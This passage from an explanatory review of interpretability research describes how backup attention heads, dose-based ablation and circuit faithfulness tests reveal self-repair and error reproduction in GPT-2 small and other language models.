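The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, so on balance they were helping. Once the circuit had been ablated, ablating them raised the logit difference by 1.08, so they were now pushing the model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is the first effect minus the second, or −2.52.

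Wang and colleagues measured an average lead of 3.56 for the right name on sentences of this kind. If the lead was similar here, ablating the circuit left the wrong name ahead by about 1.2, while ablating every head left the two names roughly level. This suggests that the wrong answers come from the remaining heads favouring "John" rather than from guessing. Those heads may favour "John" only because the circuit is missing.

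### Ranking heads by how much more they matter

Testing every group of heads is impossible, since 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ groups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, avoid this by having the researcher name a primary set, meaning the components already known to do the job. For IOI these are the three name movers, which leaves 141 other heads as candidates. The search has five steps:

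1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and measure the change from the logits in step 3.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

A head scores zero if it has no effect in either condition or the same effect in both. The highest-ranked heads are those whose effects grow the most when the primary set is missing.

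The method measures the size of a change over all the logits, not just those of the two names. If v_i is the change in the logit of word i, and p_i is the intact model's probability for that word, then

size = Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p_i v_i

This is the variance of the changes, with likely words counting for more. For example, if the intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 80% and an ablation lowers only that logit by 1, the size is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 0.16. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a size of zero, because the probabilities stay the same. The researcher can calculate the size without knowing the right answer. But squaring the changes removes their direction, so a head that does more harm once the name movers are gone can rank as high as one that helps more.

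Gong and colleagues prove that the usual measurements on the intact model can't always replace the second condition. Their proof uses a gate like the one in this example. The primary component adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", and a backup adds the 3 instead if the primary is missing. A third component is equally active, but nothing uses its output.

| Components ablated | Added to the logit of "Mary" |
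|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Backup | 3 |
| Irrelevant component | 3 |
| Primary | 3 |
| Primary and backup | 0 |
| Primary and irrelevant component | 3 |

While the primary is present, the backup and the irrelevant component have the same activity, and ablating either has no effect. Small changes to their activity also have no effect, so both gradients are zero. Any score that uses only these facts must rate the two components equally. Once the primary is removed, ablating the backup lowers performance by 3, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

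The proof covers only scores computed from each component alone. Measurements of the intact model can also show how components relate to each other, such as whether two heads tend to be active on the same prompts, and these relationships are quite informative.

### How well the search finds known backups

Gong and colleagues tested each ranking directly against the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had documented. They scored it by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

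| How the heads were ranked | Condition measured | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP*, an estimate of that effect from gradients | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers | Ablated | 0.758 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Growth in the AtP* estimate | Both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
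| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |
| Growth in direct effect on the two names | Both | 0.971 |

The main comparison is 0.941 against 0.665, the best result for a standard importance score in the intact model. AtP* does almost as well when it also uses both conditions, so much of the improvement comes from comparing them. But a score based on similar activity reached 0.93 without ablating anything, so these backups could be detected in the intact model, although standard importance scores mostly missed them. The score based on attention did even better, but it requires knowing in advance what a name mover attends to.

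An AUC of 0.941 also makes the ranking seem more useful than it would be in practice, because only eight of the 141 candidates were known backups. The top eight heads included four of them, and the top 20 included six. Some of the other four heads in the top eight may be undocumented backups, but the labels don't show whether they are.

The labels favour this kind of method because Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers. Growth in direct effect, the ranking closest to their procedure, scored highest. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attended to the right name and could copy it but contributed little. Conditional co-ablation recovered these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Three of the five heads are also on the original list, so the two lists aren't independent.

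A more demanding control tests whether any equally disruptive ablation would expose the same heads. It resembles a size-matched null, but it ablates other real heads instead of adding a shuffled perturbation. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. When these replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. This result is good evidence that the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much the ablation disrupts the model.

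They also tested whether the heads in the ranking support the answer. They ablated the name movers and held the top eight heads at their intact outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond to the ablation. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. Holding the top eight heads from AtP* lowered it by 1.36, although none of those is a documented backup, so other heads must also respond in ways that help.

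This doesn't show that the backups were idle before the ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that on IOI, name movers and compensating heads already oppose each other in the intact model.

### Other tasks and models

Outside IOI, no documented backups exist to check against. Gong and colleagues instead measured how much each head repaired by holding it at its intact output after an ablation and recording the extra loss. They did this in GPT-2 small for four types of primary set and three forms of prompt. The ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. So on these tasks, a head's high rank is weak evidence of how much it will repair.

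They also tested eight other language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on random sequences that repeat. The primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed the first time. Each method chose ten more heads to ablate along with them. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than randomly chosen heads in all eight models, 6.7 times as much on average. Those chosen by AtP*, applied to the intact model, averaged 6.86 times as much damage as random choices. Qwen2.5-7B raised both averages considerably, with a ratio of about 22 for each method.

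The second condition brought no clear advantage on this test. The test is also weak for identifying backups, because ablating ten heads that were important all along would do a lot of damage too. In three of the eight models, ablating the next ten induction heads did more damage than ablating the heads chosen by co-ablation.

### What the search can still miss

The search doesn't take much compute. For IOI, it needs 283 runs over the prompts, two for each candidate and one for the ablated primary set, plus the intact run. Measuring how each candidate interacts with each name mover separately takes 567 runs and gives a slightly lower AUC of 0.927. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the whole search took about six minutes on one GPU.

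The greater difficulty is that someone has to choose the primary set. GPT-2 small has almost half a million possible sets of three heads, and a poor choice can lower the AUC. Adding one irrelevant head to the name movers lowered it to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Leaving out one or two of the name movers did not lower it, so it seems safer to choose too few heads than too many.

That advice would fail if three components could each do the job alone. Ablating any one or two of them would change nothing, so every individual effect and every pairwise interaction would be zero. If the primary set contained only the first component, the second would keep the third hidden, so a researcher would have to include both to reveal the third. Backups can also have their own backups, so the researcher then has to add the backups already found to the primary set and search again.

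*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit using parity, where the output is 1 if an odd number of three inputs are on. Replacing any one input with a random value makes the output random, so no single input or pair predicts anything. Some standard pairwise scores are zero for every pair, while others are 1/4 or −1/4 for each pair, although the effect belongs to all three inputs together. The paper also tests all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. L9H9 scored −0.05 by itself, but its score ranged from −0.27 to 0.53 depending on the state of the other nine.

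Conditional co-ablation partly avoids this limit because it ablates the whole primary set at once. The change in a candidate's effect on each logit then equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set, whether they involve one primary component or several. But these interactions can cancel. For example, a backup might be able to replace either of two primary heads but need the other one's output to work. Its effect grows by 1 when only one primary head is ablated and doesn't change when both are. The two pairwise interactions are +1 each and the three-way interaction is −2, so the search gives this backup a score of zero.

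Testing every subset of a group of neurons would reveal such a backup, but this is practical only for small groups. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Copying the neurons' values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the models answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Across all the questions, copying the values of all 12 neurons shifted the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the shift alone.

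This looks like overdetermination of the wrong answer, because changing any one of several separate subsets of neurons was enough to produce it. If the neurons had been backups for the right answer, "Scar", changing one subset would have left that answer in place. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, and separate sufficient subsets were much more common when the right answer had a small lead (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a larger one (4 of 13). The most likely explanation is that many different changes are large enough to erase a small lead.

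Denoising may help choose the primary set. On IOI, the three heads with the largest pure effects are the three name movers, so a researcher could have found them without knowing the circuit, then used conditional co-ablation to look for their backups. This wouldn't work for a primary component like L5H5, whose pure effect is almost zero because it depends on other heads.

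## Do backups switch on, or were they acting all along?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that a backup component always responds to its input in the same way. Ablating an earlier component changes that input, so the backup's output changes too, which can look like a rescue. The word "backup" suggests instead a component that waits for another one to fail, like the one in the gate that Gong and colleagues used for their proof.

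### Why a single ablation can't decide

Here are two invented components that both respond to a signal from an earlier one. The numbers are what each adds to the right answer's margin:

| Strength of the earlier signal | Component that switches on | Component with a fixed response |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary ablation study measures only the first and last rows, where the two components contribute the same amount. The second component contributes 2 − 2 × strength. It adds nothing at full strength only because its constant push of 2 and its response of −2 cancel. If the earlier signal became stronger than usual, the second component would push against the right answer, while the first would stay at zero.

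To tell them apart, a researcher has to weaken the signal in steps.

### From deletion to dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* does this with a true-or-false task. The researchers gave short factual statements to four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Rome". For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs. They defined the margin as the average logit of several spellings of the right answer ("true", "True" and so on) minus the average for the wrong one.

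In each model, giving one or two neurons the activity they have on the partner statement cut this margin by 53% to 57%. The researchers call these neurons the core.

The dose describes how much of the core's usual signal is left. Suppose a core neuron has an activity of a_own on the current statement and a_partner on its partner, with a midpoint m. Forcing its activity to v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a_own − a_partner)

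If the neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, an activity of 6 is a dose of +1 (the intact model), 4 is a dose of 0 (no information about which of the two statements it is) and 2 is a dose of −1 (the signal of the opposite class). Doses below −1 exaggerate the opposite signal.

The researchers then measured what a later component contributes at each dose. They held the core at that dose and replaced the later component's activity with its activity on the partner statement, where they had given the core the same dose. The resulting fall in the margin is the component's contribution, E. A positive E means that the component supports the right answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. Their proposed law is a straight line:

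E(λ) = constant + slope × λ

The constant is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal. It can differ between true and false statements, but the slope is the same for both. A component with a positive slope is a relay. It passes on the core's signal and contributes less as that signal weakens. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, which contributes more as the signal weakens.

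### One counterweight at three doses

Neuron 8773 in Mistral's last layer raises the logit of "false". Averaged over both kinds of statement, its constant is about −0.39 and its slope about −0.40:

- At +1, its contribution is −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, so it opposes the right answer in the intact model.
- At 0, its contribution is −0.39, so it still opposes the right answer, but half as much.
- At −1, its contribution is −0.39 + 0.40 = 0.01, which is practically nothing.

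The measured values at the two ends were −0.76 and +0.04. The neuron pushes against the right answer on both true and false statements, so it must push towards "false" more strongly when the statement is true.

An ablation that brought the core to a dose of 0 would raise this neuron's contribution by 0.40. A self-repair study would count that as compensation, even though the neuron would still oppose the right answer. Some counterweights do switch to supporting the right answer. At a dose of −1, one neuron in Gemma supplied about 30% of the remaining margin on true statements, although it had opposed the right answer in the intact model. Normalisation can't explain such reversals, because it multiplies a contribution by a positive number, which never changes its sign.

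The name "counterweight" is slightly misleading, because components get it based on their slope alone. Another Mistral neuron has a constant of +0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes only 0.002 in the intact model and looks dormant, like the second invented component. A direction in one of Mistral's attention heads has a constant of +0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it supports the right answer from the start and supports it more as the core weakens.

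### How good is the line?

To choose components to test, the researchers searched the weights for neurons and other directions that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". Of these, 81 came late enough in the network to receive the core's signal, and 68 of those had a slope reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for components in general, because the search covered only those with a recognisable connection to truth or falsity.

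The count of 68 shows that these components respond to the core, but not that they all respond linearly. A better test of linearity used doses of +½ and −½, measured after the lines had been fitted to +1, 0 and −1. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variation in the new measurements. One of Mistral's strongest opposing neurons was an exception. It is among the 68, but its line predicted its responses at the new doses no better than its average did.

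The new doses also lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would predict their effects fairly well. A curve with one bend, drawn through the same three doses, predicted them considerably better than the straight line did. The response is therefore smooth and close to linear, with a slight bend. This is hard to reconcile with a component that does nothing until the core has lost half its signal and then switches on fully.

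But the lines describe averages over hundreds of pairs, and an average can hide switches. If a neuron switched on at a dose of +½ for some statements, 0 for others and −½ for the rest, its average contribution would rise steadily. Plotting the response for single pairs would show whether this happens.

The weights give separate evidence of a standing connection. For each component, the researchers measured how closely the direction the core writes to matches the directions the component reads from, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this match and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 in Llama to 0.82 in Gemma. The match doesn't predict the slope's sign, and it correlates about as strongly with the component's contribution in the intact model. A close match doesn't favour either account, because a dormant backup would also need to detect the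 core's signal.

The same components also responded in the pretrained versions of all four models, before instruction tuning. Whatever the right account is, the response seems to come from ordinary pretraining.

### Where ordinary ablations fall on the scale

Any value that a researcher inserts into the core corresponds to some dose, whether or not the researcher intended one. For the invented neuron with an activity of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, the doses are:

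| Value inserted | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Each statement's own value | +1 | +1 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Balanced mean (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |
| Value from a true statement (6) | +1 | −1 |
| Value from a false statement (2) | −1 | +1 |

Zero ablation is far from neutral here. An activity of 0 is even lower than the neuron's usual activity on false statements, so later components receive an exceptionally strong "false" signal for both statements. On the true statement, the ablation reverses the signal and pushes it past the usual level for false statements. On the false statement, it doubles the correct signal. Zero ablation would be neutral only if the midpoint were zero, which is rare for neurons that specialise in a task.

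Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference set is balanced. If 75% of the reference statements belong to the same class as the statement under test, the average dose is +0.5. The dose for a single pair can also be far from the average. Suppose the neuron's activity is 4.2 on one true statement and 3.8 on its partner, and the overall mean is 4.5. The dose on the true statement is then 2 × (4.5 − 4) / 0.4 = 2.5, because dividing by the small gap between the two activities magnifies a small error. In the real data, some doses under mean ablation were as large as 5.1.

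Resampling from a balanced set of similar statements draws a donor of the same class about half the time. A same-class donor gives a dose near +1 and changes almost nothing, while an opposite-class donor gives a dose near −1. If a counterweight has a slope of −0.4, its contribution differs by 0.8 between the two kinds of donor, even though its slope stays the same. This variation may explain part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found when they measured self-repair on single tokens.

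A constant replacement also can't reverse the core's signal on both classes at once, as the table shows for zero, whereas the paired swap can because it inserts a different value for each statement. The reversals at −1 and below therefore come from a stronger intervention than ordinary ablation, and they don't show that the same components would support the right answer after ordinary ablation.

### The same test on the IOI heads

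The IOI circuit is a useful second test because other researchers had already identified its heads. For this task, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses two of GPT-2 small's three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core, and 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged. Ten heads of the known circuit are in the two layers after the core, where its signal can reach them. They include the third name mover, L10H0, which the paper leaves free to respond.

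Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, the head known for copy suppression, had by far the steepest slope at −0.886, followed by L11H2 at −0.127. The third name mover was also a counterweight, with a slope of −0.055, so it responds to the loss of the other two the same way the backups do.

Two of the remaining three heads barely responded. The third, L11H10, had a curved response, but it became almost straight when the researchers also controlled L10H7's dose. L11H10 receives the name movers' signal largely through L10H7, whose own response was changing at the same time, so the curve is not good evidence against the law.

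Mean ablation of these name movers gave a typical dose very close to 0. But the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of the pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9. The same method can therefore give quite different doses to two heads with the same job.

### What happened to each backup

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the eight documented backups one at a time, before and after ablating all three name movers. They ablated heads by replacing their outputs with values from sentences with unrelated names. The first two columns show how much the logit difference falls when they ablate each backup, so a negative number means that the head was lowering it. The last column gives the slopes from the dose experiment.

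| Head | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the name movers | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.127 |
| L10H2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | −0.084 |
| L10H6 | +0.18 | +0.27 | not reliable |
| L11H9 | +0.05 | +0.11 | −0.018 |
| L9H7 | +0.34 | +0.36 | out of reach |
| L10H1 | +0.11 | +0.13 | not reliable |
| L9H0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | out of reach |
| L10H10 | +0.11 | +0.10 | −0.018 |
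| L10H7 (negative name mover) | −1.25 | +0.27 | −0.886 |

L10H2 comes closest to the usual idea of a backup, since it did little before the ablation and six times as much after it. L11H2 went from harmful to helpful. The three name-mover-like backups that barely changed are L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0. L9H0's own output can't respond to the loss of the name movers, because it is in the same layer as two of them and before the third.

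The two experiments give similar rankings of the heads that respond most, with L10H7 first in both, followed by L11H2 and L10H2. The sizes of the responses differ more. Lowering the dose from +1 to 0 should raise L11H2's contribution by about 0.13, but ablating all three name movers raised it by 0.60.

Part of the gap may come from L10H0, which the dose experiment did not control. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that ablating only L9H9, the strongest name mover, changed L11H2's effect by just 0.008. L11H2 might switch on only when all three name movers are ablated. It might also respond mainly to the other two, or L10H0 might make up for the loss of L9H9 before the signal reaches L11H2. Lowering all three name movers' doses together in small steps would help distinguish the first explanation from the other two.

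### How much of the disagreement is real?

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but their measurements are compatible with the backups being somewhat active all along. In the intact model, the eight backups together directly contributed 0.57 to a logit difference of 2.57, more than a fifth of the total. After the name movers were removed, the backups' contribution roughly tripled to 1.68, and the logit difference was still 2.29.

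Adding up the eight backups' separate effects in the table gives a similar result, 0.45 before the ablation and 1.51 after. L11H2 accounts for 56% of this rise and L10H2 for 25%. About a third of the total rise comes from L11H2 no longer doing harm. The total can therefore triple while three of the most name-mover-like heads hardly change.

These sums are only a rough comparison, because Gong and colleagues measured direct effects, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects. A head could copy "Mary" more strongly after the ablation and still have the same total effect, if later heads suppressed the extra copying. The slopes from the dose experiment aren't in quite the same units either, because that experiment replaced each head's output with its value from a sentence where the other name was right.

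Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers. A fixed response would produce this pattern, but so would a group of switches if the switching point differed between heads or sentences. The dose experiment is therefore the strongest evidence for a fixed response in this circuit, because single heads changed almost linearly in it.

That experiment doesn't rule out true switching elsewhere. It covers ten heads on one task, and the larger experiment covers a single true-or-false judgement at one answer position. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* leaves open the possibility that some component has no connection to the core's signal in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. The line also fails for most components beyond a dose of −1. For neuron 8773 in Mistral, it predicts a contribution of 0.80 at −3 and 2.39 at −7, but the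 measured averages were 1.16 and 1.59. The neuron responds more strongly than predicted at first and then levels off.

### What each account says about a component's normal job

A dormant component does nothing, or something unrelated, in the intact model, so its ability to take over needs a separate explanation. A researcher could leave it out of a description of how the intact model finds "Mary", but would need to include a component with a fixed response. A component that opposes the right answer may keep the model from becoming too confident, much as L10H7 does when it suppresses repeated words. Its apparent rescue of the answer after ablation would then be a side effect of this normal job.

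If the later component is dormant, ablating it while the core is intact should change nothing. Replacing neuron 8773's activity with its value from the partner statement raised Mistral's margin by about 0.76, so that neuron was already active while the core was intact.

This question is hard to answer for components that contribute almost nothing in the intact model, such as the Mistral neuron at 0.002. The experiments used doses no higher than +1, the intact level. Over that range, a backup that switches on as soon as the core weakens would produce the same straight line as a component that was always acting but whose constant and slope happen to cancel at +1. Raising the core to a dose of +2 would distinguish them. If the neuron was always acting, its contribution should fall to −0.091, given its constant of +0.095 and slope of −0.093, whereas a dormant backup's contribution should stay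 at zero.

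## Does a circuit that gives the right answers also explain the wrong ones?

The ablations so far removed a few components and left the rest of the network running. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and see how much of the model's behaviour the circuit produces by itself. Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit this way. They kept its 26 heads, each only at the word positions where it performs its function in the circuit, and replaced all other head outputs with averages, as in their test of the name movers, but left the MLP blocks running.

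### Faithful on average

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit on its own matches the full model. Wang and colleagues measured it by the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name. The circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the full model's difference.

An average like this can hide every mistake the model makes. Suppose a model has a logit difference of 4 on 99 prompts and −1 on one prompt, where it picks the wrong name. Its average is 3.95. A circuit that scores 3.5 on all 100 prompts recovers 89% of that average but picks the right name on the prompt the model gets wrong.

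In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the IOI circuit matched GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts. On a few prompts it recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, which can happen when the model's difference is close to zero. The average score also depended on how they ablated the rest of the model. When they cut individual connections between components instead of replacing whole heads, the circuit's median score rose well above 100%.

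### Scoring the errors separately

Zhang and colleagues therefore split exact agreement into two figures:

- Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives.
- Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers for which the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

In the invented example, overall agreement is 99% even though correct agreement is 100% and error agreement is 0%. Errors are similarly rare in the real data, where GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A rule that always picked the right name would therefore match the model 99.1% of the time.

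The study covered IOI, a docstring task and six combinations of models and tasks from a public benchmark. In the docstring task, a small attention-only model reads a Python function and picks the next argument in its description from 14 candidates. The benchmark tasks were subtraction and two sets of multiple-choice science questions, with models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. For IOI and docstring, Zhang and colleagues ran each circuit under mean, resample and optimal ablation.

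People had worked out some of the tested circuits by hand, and three automated methods found the others. ACDC goes through connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. All three were set to find circuits that match the model's full output probabilities, whether or not the model's answer was right.

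| Task and circuit | Ablation of the rest | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, by hand (26 heads) | Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, by hand (26 heads) | Resample | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| IOI, ACDC (402 connections) | Mean | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI, Edge Pruning (about 260 connections) | Mean | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| IOI, EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | Mean | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Docstring, by hand (8 heads) | Mean | 77.1% | 35.8% |
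| Docstring, by hand (8 heads) | Resample | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG (500 connections) | Mean | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG (500 connections) | Resample | 66.3% | 66.3% |

Under mean ablation, every IOI circuit reproduced nearly all of the model's correct answers but fewer than half of its errors. Optimal ablation widened this gap for the handmade circuit, which reproduced 100% of the correct answers and 10% of the errors. This is probably because the model got 99% of the prompts used to fit the ablation constants right, so constants that favoured the right name fitted well.

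The docstring circuit from EAP-IG is the main exception. It matched the model's errors as often as its right answers under resampling, and slightly more often under mean ablation. The gap between the two also shrank for the handmade docstring circuit under resampling, but mostly because that circuit stopped reproducing the right answers.

### Are errors just rare, or just close calls?

Errors are rare in IOI, so a search method has few to learn from, but this can't be the whole explanation. Gemma got 38% of the harder science questions wrong in the data used to find its circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80.3% of Gemma's right answers and only 54.4% of its errors. Giving IOI errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

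Another possibility is that models mostly err when two answers are nearly tied, so any small disturbance changes the result. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that had about the same gap between the model's top two logits. If near-ties were the whole explanation, the circuit should fail to reproduce the errors as often as it fails to reproduce the paired right answers.

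On IOI, the handmade circuit did not explain the wrong answers. Under mean ablation, it still matched 94.9% of the paired right answers but only 14.8% of the errors. On the harder science questions, a Llama circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of the errors, but only 46.7% of the paired right answers. For that circuit, close calls explain the whole gap between right answers and errors. Other gaps on the science questions shrank but did not disappear.

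The IOI result shows that the circuit leans towards the right name, so its mistakes on close calls aren't simply random. This could be because it lacks whatever makes the model fail on particular prompts, or because all its logits are shifted slightly in one direction.

### Restoring 63 missing pieces

To find out, Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the handmade IOI circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a particular head at a particular position in the sentence, such as the last word or the first mention of a name. Gradients gave a shortlist at every step, and they then tested the shortlisted additions on all the training prompts. They scored each enlarged circuit by

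error agreement − 8 × (loss of correct agreement beyond 0.005) − λ × (number of additions)

where λ is a small penalty for size. With agreement written as a fraction, a circuit that lost 1.5 percentage points of correct agreement would pay for one of them, and would have to gain eight points of error agreement to make up for it.

The final version added 63 of these head-position nodes. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its right answers, so overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 points, too little to show the improvement on errors. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point that the search was supposed to allow.

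One control added 63 random nodes with the same structure as the selected ones and reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%. Adding random nodes of this kind therefore helps somewhat, but much less than adding the selected ones. A second control added no heads and shifted the original circuit's logits towards the wrong name until correct agreement fell to the same 98.9%. It reproduced 46 of the errors (20.4%), compared with 169 for the repaired circuit.

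The second control is particularly important in a task with two answers, because a circuit can reproduce more errors just by choosing the wrong name more often. The shift moves every prompt by the same amount. The repaired circuit did much better than the shift because it picked out which prompts the model would get wrong. It also held up under resampling, where error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement also rose.

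### How "bone" helps turn Sara into Courtney

One error occurs on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is "Sara", but GPT-2 small ranks "Courtney" higher. The repaired circuit makes the same error, while the original circuit ranks "Sara" higher.

In the original circuit, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, "Courtney". The added heads bring in information from other words, including the object, "bone". This changes what the S-inhibition heads read at the second "Courtney", which in turn changes the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where they attend. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it, which gives the wrong answer. They were already in the original circuit, but without the added heads they didn't receive the input that causes this error.

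Zhang and colleagues tested this route on all 137 newly reproduced errors. Copying only the altered inhibition signal into the original circuit's name-mover queries produced the wrong name on 120 of them. They also replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from the word "snack", leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. The repaired circuit then gave the right name on 107 prompts. When they repeated this but held the S-inhibition heads at their earlier outputs, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore affects the answer partly through these heads and partly by some other route.

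A second route begins at the right name. Five heads in the first layer change how the network represents that name, which makes the name movers less likely to retrieve it and the negative name movers more likely to retrieve and suppress it. Restoring this change alone reproduced 35 errors. Since 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137, at least 18 errors could come from either route alone.

Earlier work had shown signs that the object matters. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which the IOI circuit's output differed most from the model's. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggested that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic.

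### When there is only one wrong answer

The IOI task has only two names to choose from, so a circuit that fails on the same prompt as the model must give the same wrong answer. Error agreement on IOI therefore shows whether the circuit fails on the same prompts, but not whether it would choose the same wrong answer from several.

Error agreement can also rise for uninteresting reasons. In another attempt to recover errors, Zhang and colleagues conditioned the replacement values outside the circuit on the model's errors. Error agreement went up, but simply shifting the logits towards the wrong name reproduced at least as many errors, with about the same loss of right answers. The replacement values may therefore have only biased the model towards the wrong name in general. The 63 additions passed a similar test, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

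Limiting the choice to two names also leaves out some of the model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%. With a logit difference of 3.56, the wrong name would get about 49% × e^(−3.56), or 1.4%, so most of the rest must go to other words. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let the model answer with any word. It failed on 20% of 300 prompts, including 42 of the 45 in which the object was "the keys". They scored each answer only as right or wrong, but many of the wrong answers may be words other than the two names.

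A task with more than two possible answers allows a stricter comparison. Suppose a model calls 100 cats "dog", and a circuit calls 60 of them "dog", 30 "cat" and 10 "horse". Error agreement is 60%. The circuit lacks the cause of the model's error in the 30 cases it gets right, and it makes a different error in the other 10. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies report these two kinds of disagreement separately.

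The docstring result is stronger evidence. A circuit that always failed when the model did, but output one of the 13 wrong arguments at random, would match 7.7% of the errors. The EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4%, so it must capture a good deal about which wrong argument the model outputs.

A default preference for some answers can produce agreement even when a task has several answer options. For one Qwen circuit on the harder science questions, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed correction to each answer option's logit. On held-out questions, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, and correct agreement rose from 59.3% to 70.3%. The circuit had apparently been missing a general preference for some options regardless of the question. Tasks with many answers therefore need a logit-shift control with a separate shift for each answer.

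### Missing parts or disturbed ones?

A circuit can also fail to reproduce an error even if it contains the right components, because those components now receive replaced inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automated methods had found for four language-model tasks. Even under resampling, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

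They then took 100 pairs with this problem and, for each pair, tried restoring up to 50 combinations of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a combination that made faithfulness favour the better circuit, both on the prompts used in the search and on new ones. This shows that a suitable combination usually exists, but not that a typical one works.

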